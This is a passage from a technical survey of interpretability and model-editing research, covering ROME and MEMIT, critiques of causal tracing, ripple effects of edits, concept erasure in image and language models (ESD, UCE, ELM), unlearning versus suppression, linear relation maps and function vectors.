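ROME changes one fact at a time, and its developers meant it as a tool for studying models. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced **MEMIT** to insert many facts together. It replaces the exact constraint with a compromise, minimising the squared error on the old and new pairs combined. If the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys and those of *M*₁ their desired values, the change to the weights is

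Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with *R* = *M*₁ − *WK*₁

*R* is the error of the current weights on the new pairs, and *C*₀ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a factor that sets how strongly to protect them. In the small example, with *C*₀ = *C*, MEMIT's formula would send (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4), only 40% of the way to the new value, but it would also change the output for (0, 1) less, moving it only to (0.2, 0.8). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, where ROME makes the new pair an equality constraint and MEMIT includes it in the error.

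MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, it changes MLP layers 3 to 8, which tracing had identified. The method first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the necessary change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Since changing one layer alters the inputs to later layers, the method recalculates the keys at each layer.

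The team inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J. Fluency here measures how varied the model's wording is, so repetitive text scores low.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

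ROME did well up to about ten edits and began to get worse at 32. By 10,000, it scored about as well as guessing. MEMIT kept most of its accuracy, although its neighbourhood success fell by about ten points. With few edits, ROME still did better on paraphrases, probably because its constraint is exact. The group later used a related closed-form edit, Unified Concept Editing, to remove concepts from image generators.

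With either method, editing a fact does not edit its reverse. "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits because both methods use the subject's name as the key.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

The argument for choosing a layer by causal tracing is that tracing finds the layers that store a fact, and that editing the weights that store a fact is the best way to change it. Meng and colleagues supported this by trying ROME at every layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked. But the tracing and editing results were both averages over many facts, and such averages can agree even if tracing gives no information about where to edit any particular fact.

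In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually make their changes. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts with strong tracing effects at that layer.

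The researchers measured success with the **rewrite score**, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, its correlation with the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. They then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
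| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once you know the layer, the tracing effect adds only 0.1 percentage points.

One weakness of this comparison is that nearly every edit succeeded, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The results also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores.

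Tracing predicted editing success best when the editing task resembled tracing as closely as possible, with noise added to the subject and the model trained to give the right answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

Hase and colleagues think tracing shows which hidden states carry information about a fact, which is a different question from which layer to edit. They do not conclude that it is wrong, and they credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

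That is close to Meng and colleagues' original conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, we would also expect edits to work throughout the middle layers. But the edits also worked at layers 1 and 25 of 28, outside the middle. If an edit succeeds almost anywhere, its success in one layer is weak evidence that the layer held the original fact. This removes much of the support that ROME seemed to give the storage hypothesis, but does not affect the tracing results.

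### How an edit can work where no fact is stored

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) proposed a mechanism for this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They were studying a more general problem, which is that changing activations along one direction can have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Their example is a network that takes a number *x* and computes three hidden values, *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*. Its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The first value varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

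We now run the network with *x* = 1 and patch in the activation from a run with *x* = 5, but only along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the difference in *h*₁ to switch on *h*₂, which never happens in an ordinary run, so this direction only seems to carry *x*.

An MLP layer can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix takes 3,072 neuron activations and returns 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input can't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of two names in a sentence. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, patching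 reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the layer's entire activation increased the preference by 8%.

They then connected this to ROME. For an input *k*, an edit adds Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k* to a layer's output. The row vector (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ detects the subject, and the column vector Λ adds the new answer. For layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found that changing the activations along a single direction could have nearly the same effect as the edit. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, almost none of the effect remained.

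An edit can work at any layer where the subject's key is distinctive and the output can still influence the answer. Many layers meet those conditions, so ROME can build a new route from the subject to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues object only to treating a successful edit as proof of where the fact was stored. They don't consider the new route a flaw in editing, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

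### The dispute over "illusions"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They show that good explanations also fail the test for illusions. In the small network above, *h*₃ clearly carries the information, and patching it changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of the *h*₃ direction counts as disconnected, because a change in *h*₃ can cancel a change in *h*₂. Without that part, the patch changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so *h*₃ would count as an illusion too.

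They also question the experiments. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 switch to the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may just force one particular answer.

The objection to the test is convincing, because a direction isn't necessarily spurious if its effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. The comparison with the full MLP activation is better evidence because it doesn't rely on that test. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer could contain two real signals that cancel each other out, but they think this is unlikely, partly because they found similar directions after replacing the MLP weights with random numbers. The objection about training on a single pair does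 little to weaken their explanation of ROME, because they based that explanation on an analysis of edits ROME had already made.

Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of a learned direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place. By this standard, even the effect of the direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated looks exaggerated, since the direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, while patching the whole state reduced it by only 123.6%. *Parasite Features* (2026) accepts that using disconnected dimensions may be harmless, but describes a related problem in which a learned map links directions that have no causal relationship in the model.

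Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the hidden state between layers, where everything the model computes for a token has to pass, and checking them with more than one kind of test. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first recommendation. It also chooses subspaces by their independence from each other rather than by the size of their effects, so it should be less likely to select a dormant route.

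### Consequences that edits miss

An edit can change the intended fact and still leave a model inconsistent. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and include it in a list of sights in Paris. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues introduce RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for such consequences, and report that prominent methods often fail to update related facts consistently. They add that their tests cover only a small share of the possible consequences.

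Some of these failures are unsurprising given how ROME works. A question about sights in Paris doesn't mention the Space Needle, so it doesn't produce the edited key. A question about which country the Space Needle is in does produce that key, but ROME computes *v*∗ to produce the word "Paris", and the same vector may not lead to "France".

Edits can also change facts that have no logical link to the new one. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these side effects mainly to correlations in the model's representations. The small example shows a simple form of this, where (0, 1) moved because the stored keys overlapped.

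Side effects add up when one edit follows another. Suppose we repair the damage in the example with a second edit that sends (0, 1) back to (0, 1), using the same *C*. The new matrix has the rows (0.25, 0) and (0.75, 1). It sends (0, 1) to the right place, but it now sends (1, 0) to (0.25, 0.75) instead of (0, 1), so the second edit undoes a quarter of the first.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that as edits accumulated, models edited with ROME or MEMIT lost earlier edits, and more and more of their facts about other subjects changed. Some single ROME edits disabled the model. MEMIT was more robust, and models edited with it lost just over a third as many facts.

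### Testing edits under realistic conditions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues argue that the usual tests make editing look much more reliable than it is. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked again. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, whereas earlier research had reported about 96%.

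Much of the difference comes from the usual test's use of *teacher forcing*, which gives the model each correct token before it predicts the next one. For example, the right answer to a question about whom the photographer Grete Stern married is "Horacio Coppola". Even if the model gets "Horacio" wrong, it is given the right name before it has to produce "Coppola". The test also stops after as many tokens as the right answer has, which hides anything false the model would have added. Yang and colleagues instead let the model write freely and had another language model judge the answer.

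| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |

WISE and GRACE, the newest methods, did worst, mostly because the edited models gave the right answer and then wrote something false. Fine-tuning, which Meng and colleagues had used as a baseline, did slightly better than ROME here.

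The problem also appears on CounterFact. In the realistic test, ROME's edits to Llama-3-8b succeeded 87.7% of the time, but only 49.1% when the researchers reworded the prompt. Meng and colleagues had reported a paraphrase score of 96.4%, but they used GPT-2 XL and only required the model to prefer the new answer to the old one, whereas the realistic test requires the model to write the new answer. ROME can still reliably change the answer to one particular prompt, but the evidence that it changes the model's knowledge of the subject more generally is much weaker.

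Results were worst after long sequences of edits, with average success of only about 10% after 1,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also criticises the usual tests for leaking the right answer, and has models generate freely after 1, 10 and 100 edits.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to limit the damage from repeated edits by restricting each change to the null space of the knowledge to be preserved, meaning the directions that the protected keys don't use. In the small example, an edit that protects only (0, 1) is possible, and gives the matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). But no edit can protect both (0, 1) and (1, 1), because together they use both dimensions. The method therefore depends on the layer having unused directions. It also addresses only one of the two problems, since preserving old answers doesn't make the model work out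 what follows from a new one.

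## Removing a concept from a model

Concept **erasure** aims to stop a model from producing something, such as a painter's style, nudity or expert advice on biological weapons, without harming its other abilities. ROME and MEMIT, by contrast, replace one answer with another. Rohit Gandikota, Bau and their co-authors have published erasure methods for image generators and language models since 2023.

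People use "erased" for three different outcomes. A model may fail to generate an image in Van Gogh's style when a prompt asks for one. It may avoid the style while its weights still hold everything needed to produce it. Or it may no longer hold that knowledge at all. The usual test is to ask for the concept by name and check whether it appears, but this can't distinguish the last two outcomes.

### Training an image model away from a concept

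The group's erasure work on images uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image, and the program removes some of it. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, can make this prediction with or without a text prompt. The difference between the two predictions shows how the prompt changes the picture.

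Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, use this difference to train a model away from a concept. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from the distribution of images that the edited model should have:

*P*new(*x*) ∝ *P*old(*x*) / *P*old(*c* | *x*)^η

An image *x* becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept *c*, and η sets the strength of the effect. By Bayes' rule, *P*(*c* | *x*) is proportional to *P*(*x* | *c*)/*P*(*x*). Taking the logarithm and its gradient turns the division into subtraction, and a diffusion model's noise predictions can stand in for the gradients. This gives the prediction that the edited model should learn:

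ε_new(*x*, *c*, *t*) = ε_old(*x*, *t*) − η[ε_old(*x*, *c*, *t*) − ε_old(*x*, *t*)]

Here ε is the predicted noise and *t* is the step. Suppose one number in the prediction is 2 without a prompt and 5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The prompt adds 3, so with η = 1 the edited model is trained to predict 2 − 3 = −1 for that prompt. A frozen copy of the original model supplies these targets, so training needs only the concept's name and no pictures.

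The effect depends on which weights the training changes. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt affects the picture through cross-attention layers, which connect words to regions of the image. A version called ESD-x changes only those layers and removes a concept mainly when the prompt names it, which works well for an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes the concept regardless of the prompt, so it is better for removing nudity, which can appear when nobody asked for it.

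To test ESD-x, the researchers asked 13 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that an image came from the same artist as five real works. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 average for real works by similar artists. After ESD-x, the imitations' average fell to 1.12.

Stronger erasure did more harm to other concepts. With η = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%. With η = 10, it removed 92% but lowered accuracy by 34%. Some erasures were also incomplete. When the team erased churches, the model dropped details such as crosses but often kept the building, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the images.

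Gandikota and colleagues claimed that ESD removes concepts permanently, and that users can't get around it even if they have the weights. They contrasted it with safety filters, which anyone running an open-weight model can switch off. ESD has no filter to switch off, but they tested only what the model generated from ordinary prompts, so they couldn't show whether the knowledge was gone.

The same training idea can adjust a concept instead of erasing it. In *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), the model learns to move towards one description and away from its opposite, such as "old" and "young". The change is stored in a low-rank adaptor, a pair of small matrices whose product the program adds to the original weights. Users can multiply that product by any number to make a person look slightly or much older without retraining. To stop an age slider from also changing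 a person's race, the researchers trained it on pairs of descriptions in which both name the same race.

### Erasing many concepts with one formula

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaced training with a formula that takes less than a minute to apply. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One helps determine which parts of the picture each word in the prompt affects, and the other determines what the word contributes there. UCE treats each matrix as an associative memory, with the word's vector *c* as the key.

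To erase an artist, the method gives the artist's name the output that the original matrix produces for a general word such as "art". If *E* is the list of concepts to erase, *P* the list to preserve, and *v*∗ the new output for each erased concept, the new matrix *W* minimises

Σ_E ‖*Wc* − *v*∗‖² + Σ_P ‖*Wc* − *W*old *c*‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*W* = (Σ_E *v*∗*c*ᵀ + Σ_P *W*old *cc*ᵀ)(Σ_E *cc*ᵀ + Σ_P *cc*ᵀ)⁻¹

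This is MEMIT's compromise between new and old pairs, and the researchers show that MEMIT's formula follows from it. In practice, MEMIT estimates what to protect from a sample of ordinary text, while UCE lets the user list the concepts to protect.

The team erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and asked an image classifier to name the object in the resulting pictures. These are the average percentages it got right:

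| Model | Erased object | Other nine objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| ESD-u | 12.6 | 63.2 |
| UCE | 2.6 | 79.8 |

UCE erased more and did less damage, even though the team gave it no list of objects to protect in this test. It also erased up to 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality. At 500 artists, quality fell sharply, and the FID rose to 72.4 from 14.5 in the original model. The researchers suggest that a model must retain a minimum number of artists to generate good images in general.

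The same formula can reduce bias when given a different target. Only 6% of the original model's pictures of a "CEO" showed women. The team adjusted the outputs for 35 professions until the model's pictures showed men and women more equally. The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

*Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on UCE's formula. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE as a baseline because it works on any generator with this kind of cross-attention, but cautions that such formulas vary in how well they preserve unrelated features.

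### Making a language model answer like a novice

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, carried ESD's idea over to text with a method called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). A language model predicts different words after an introduction saying that the author is an expert in a subject than after one saying that the author is a novice. ELM uses the ratio between the two predictions to set a new target for each next word:

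*P*target(word) ∝ *P*(word) × [*P*(word | novice) / *P*(word | expert)]^η

For example, suppose a technical term normally has a probability of 0.2, but 0.3 after the expert introduction and 0.05 after the novice one. With η = 1, its new score is 0.2 × 0.05/0.3, or about 0.03. A vague word with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 in the same three cases gets 0.1 × 0.2/0.05, or 0.4. The method then rescales the scores of all possible words to add up to 1, and the edited model will be much more likely to produce the vague word than the technical term.

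The team trained low-rank adaptors on the model's early layers to match this target on texts about the unwanted subject and to keep the model's original predictions on other texts. Earlier work on locating facts had pointed to early and middle layers, but tracing predicted poorly where edits would succeed, so the team's own comparison of layers is better support for the choice.

Gandikota and colleagues set four criteria for success:

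- **Innocence:** the model no longer shows knowledge of the subject.
- **Specificity:** it keeps its other abilities.
- **Seamlessness:** it still writes fluently when someone asks about the subject.
- **Robustness:** it withstands deliberate attempts to bring the knowledge back.

They measured innocence with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%, and specificity with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They measured seamlessness by the perplexity that a separate language model assigned to the text. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable and usually more fluent. The table compares ELM with RMU, an earlier method that pushes a model's activations towards random vectors when it processes text about the subject.

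| Model and method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, ELM and RMU erased about equally well, but ELM left the text much more fluent. On Llama, ELM erased far more than RMU and kept more general knowledge, though its text was less predictable. ELM also reduced the scores of much larger models to near the level of guessing. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, fell from 82.4% to about 33% on biosecurity.

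Training the model to preserve its other predictions was essential. Without that training, Zephyr's MMLU score fell to 23.6%, about the same as guessing. Even with it, accuracy fell slightly on harmless subjects close to the erased ones. Answers could also be fluent but empty, such as a reply to a question about two families of viruses that began "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant."

ELM's target describes what the model should write, so a model could meet it by either losing its expertise or hiding it. The edited model withstood an automated attack that got the original model to answer a dangerous question. The team also trained linear probes to read the correct answers from the edited model's hidden states, and these did little better than guessing at any layer. This is better evidence of removal than the test scores, but a linear probe can miss knowledge stored in a more complicated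 form. Gandikota and colleagues warn that their method could create "a false sense of security" if their measures fail to detect what remains.

### Avoidance or removal

With researchers at New York University, the group revisited its earlier claims about image models. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish *guidance-based avoidance*, which redirects the model away from a concept, from *destruction-based removal*, which makes the concept unlikely regardless of what guides the model. They compared seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept in images from five of the methods.

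| Method | Erased concept, when named | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at the concept. The task vector method first trains a copy to get better at it, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. All five methods worked by the measure in the middle column, but Lu and colleagues found that apparently erased concepts can often be recovered, especially after UCE or ESD, which they classify as avoidance methods.

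This contradicts the 2023 claim that nobody could circumvent ESD, and Gandikota and Bau co-wrote both papers. UCE's result makes sense because UCE changes how the model processes an object's name but leaves most of the weights that generate the object unchanged.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger. A model that has lost the concept but still follows the prompt should settle on something similar, while a model with disturbed guidance should draw more varied pictures. Gradient ascent and the task vector often led to one consistent replacement, and ESD led to a variety. The researchers acknowledge that avoidance can produce consistent replacements too, so this test supports their classification but can't prove it. Some models passed one kind of test and failed another, so they recommend using several.

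The methods that removed concepts more thoroughly did more damage to unrelated ones. This trade-off may be avoidable. Gradient ascent is imprecise, and its side effects may come from how it changes the weights rather than from the loss of the concept. It is also unclear how much a perfect method should remove. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also affect Edvard Munch's. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for targeting one concept without considering which others are related to it.

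### Removing information and preventing an output

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) examines what these methods can do for law and policy. Bau is one of its many co-authors, who include computer scientists and legal scholars. The paper distinguishes *removal*, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model, from *suppression*, which makes certain outputs less likely. By these definitions, ESD, UCE and ELM are suppression methods, because they alter a model that has already learned from the data.

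Suppressing a concept doesn't remove it, since the information may remain in the weights. If a law requires a company to delete someone's data from a model, making the model less likely to repeat the data probably won't be enough. The surest way to remove the data is to train a new model without it, which is often too expensive.

Removing material from a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce something similar either. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World. The model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Removing every picture that might contribute to such an image would also remove many that nobody objects to, such as pictures of other cartoon mice.

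The same problem arises with dangerous knowledge. A model may be able to work out the formula for a toxic molecule from ordinary school chemistry, and deleting all school chemistry would be excessive. A user can also supply the removed information in the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as if it had never been removed.

Cooper and colleagues therefore want policymakers to decide which goal a rule serves before they accept unlearning as a way to comply with it. If a person objects that a company used their data without consent, suppressing outputs may not address the complaint. If the concern is that a model imitates a copyrighted character, suppression comes closer to addressing it, but courts would have to accept that it will sometimes fail.

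## Relations as linear maps and tasks as vectors

Editing and erasure change a model's answers but don't show how the model normally gets from a subject to an answer. Geva and colleagues had found that a model first collects many properties of a subject and then extracts the one relevant to the prompt. The Northeastern group looked for a simple description of that second step and found that, for some relations, it is close to multiplying by a single matrix. They then found that a single vector can make a model perform a task it would otherwise have to infer from examples.

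### One matrix for each relation

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let *s* be the hidden state of the subject's last token at a middle layer, and *o* the final hidden state from which the model reads the answer, "trumpet". The model computes *o* from *s* through many non-linear layers, which together form a function *F*. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether *F* is nearly linear. Close to any one subject *s*₀, a smooth function is always roughly linear:

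*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *W*(*s* − *s*₀) = *Ws* + *b*, with *b* = *F*(*s*₀) − *Ws*₀

The matrix *W* is the Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each number in *o* changes with each number in *s*. These rates can differ between subjects, so an approximation made for Miles Davis could fail for the tuba player Carol Jantsch. The hypothesis is that for some relations, the same *W* and *b* work for almost every subject.

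To find them, the researchers took eight subjects whose answers the model knew. They put the other seven facts in the prompt as examples, calculated *W* and *b* for each subject, and averaged them. They then multiplied *W* by a constant, β, so that the final map is

*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

The constant β is there because the averaged *W* underestimates how much *o* changes from one subject to another. In four relations the team checked, the real change was between 2.5 and 4.3 times as large as *W* predicted. The team relates this underestimate to layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the model. Using β = 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J raised the average share of correct predictions from 43% to 59%.

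They tested the map in two ways. **Faithfulness** is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same answer. It could be high even if the model never used the information in this form, so the second test, **causality**, runs the map backwards to change the answer. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers took the final state *o*′ from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens and changed *s* by

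Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

An exact inverse would magnify noise in directions where *W* has almost no effect, so they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions. They counted the edit as a success if "guitar" became the model's top prediction.

### Relations that decode well and relations that don't

The test covered 47 relations, including facts, common sense, word forms, and stereotypes such as the gender people associate with a job. The researchers counted only cases where the model itself gave the right answer. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for 22 of the 46 relations with published scores. These are some of the best and worst:

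| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Opposite of an adjective | 95 | 69% | 86% |
| Country of a landmark | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Maker of a product | 30 | 31% | 54% |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 21% | 49% |
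| Father of a person | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J could name the CEOs of dozens of companies, so it must recall them in some way that this map doesn't capture. Hernandez and colleagues note that the answers in the worst cases are mostly names of people or companies, and suggest that there are too many for the model to encode linearly at one layer. But the number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because product makers decode much worse than past tenses despite having fewer than half as many possible answers. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) examines which relations decode linearly.

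Some of the scores are too high because the researchers compared only the first token of each answer. For example, faithfulness was 64% for the relation between a person and the university they attended, but the names of the 69 universities in the data start with only 37 different tokens, and many start with "University of".

Adding a fixed vector to *s* without multiplying by a matrix was less faithful than the map, as was a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples. The map also worked poorly on the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had added anything to it. This fits the earlier evidence that those layers collect a subject's properties.

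Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. The team chose the layer and number of directions for each relation to maximize causality, which probably inflates those scores. But the edits worked about as well as replacing *s* with the other subject's entire hidden state, as they should if the map is a good approximation.

Faithfulness also depends on the layer. In GPT-J, the sport an athlete plays was easy to decode from layers 7 to 17, but faithfulness dropped sharply in later layers. The researchers suspect that later layers discard information about the subject to make room for information about the next word. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came directly after the athlete's name, faithfulness no longer dropped.

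The team also used the maps to look for facts that a model's output contradicts. A prompt might state twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then start the same sentence again. On 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J's top answer was true only 2% of the time. When the team applied the relation's map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the top answer was true 54% of the time. A false answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

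A hidden state can also contain information about tokens beyond the next one. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used linear approximations and interventions on GPT-J to predict tokens two or more positions ahead from the hidden state of a single token. At some layers, these predictions matched the model's own later predictions with more than 48% accuracy.

### Extracting a function vector

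The prompts for the linear maps named the relation in words, but a model can also infer it from examples, as in "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". This is **in-context learning**, in which a model performs a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Todd, Li and colleagues looked in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) for where the model represents the task itself rather than any particular answer.

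They started with a rough test. They averaged GPT-J's hidden state at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added the average to a run on a single word without examples. At layer 12, this made the model produce the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a more precise representation, they turned to the attention heads, because these are the components that bring information from the examples to the last token. Their method has six steps:

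1. Write prompts with ten example pairs and a final query. For each task, record every head's output at the last token and average it over 100 prompts. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one query.
2. Make **shuffled prompts** by randomly reassigning the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average for the task. The increase in the probability of the right answer is that head's indirect effect.
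4. Average the indirect effect over many shuffled prompts and tasks, and rank the heads by it.
5. Add up the top heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's **function vector**.
6. Add the function vector to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, at one layer about a third of the way through the model.

If *A* is the set of top heads and *ā*(*t*) is a head's average output for task *t*, then

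*v*(*t*) = Σ_A *ā*(*t*) and *h*′ = *h* + *v*(*t*)

The team used the top ten of GPT-J's 448 heads, but needed 100 for the largest model they tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Within each model, they used the same heads for every task, so the vectors differ only because the heads' average outputs differ. The top heads come from several layers, so adding their outputs at one layer is a simplification, but adding each output at its own layer worked about equally well.

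A shortened antonym prompt with three examples might be "hot: cold, tall: short, wet: dry, big:", and a shuffled version "hot: dry, tall: cold, wet: short, big:". Suppose the model gives "small" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt, and 0.15 when one head's output is replaced with its average over correctly paired antonym prompts. That head's indirect effect is the difference, 0.05, which is close to the average of 0.053 for the strongest head in GPT-J. No single head restores the answer, so the method combines several.

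The resulting vector also worked in prompts that look nothing like the examples. GPT-J normally continued "When I think of maximum, I usually" with a phrase about the maximum number of people. With the antonym vector added at layer 9, it wrote "think of minimum". The vector could even override the prompt's instructions, as when the model completed "The word injure can be understood as a synonym for" with "heal".

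### Accuracy with and without the vector

Todd and colleagues built more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six: antonyms, capitalising a word, capitals of countries, English to French, past tenses and plurals. They tested the vectors on shuffled prompts and on **zero-shot** prompts, which contain a query but no examples. The table gives average accuracy on the six tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Shuffled, no vector | Shuffled, with vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
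|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The researchers tested only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Including the other queries made little difference in GPT-J.

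The zero-shot results are the better evidence because a zero-shot prompt gives no clue about what kind of word the answer should be. A shuffled prompt still shows that the answer is, for example, a capital city or a French word, and the models got many of the shuffled prompts right without help. Selecting heads also made a large difference in the zero-shot tests. Adding the average of the whole hidden state instead, as in the team's rough test, raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy on the six tasks to only 9.5%.

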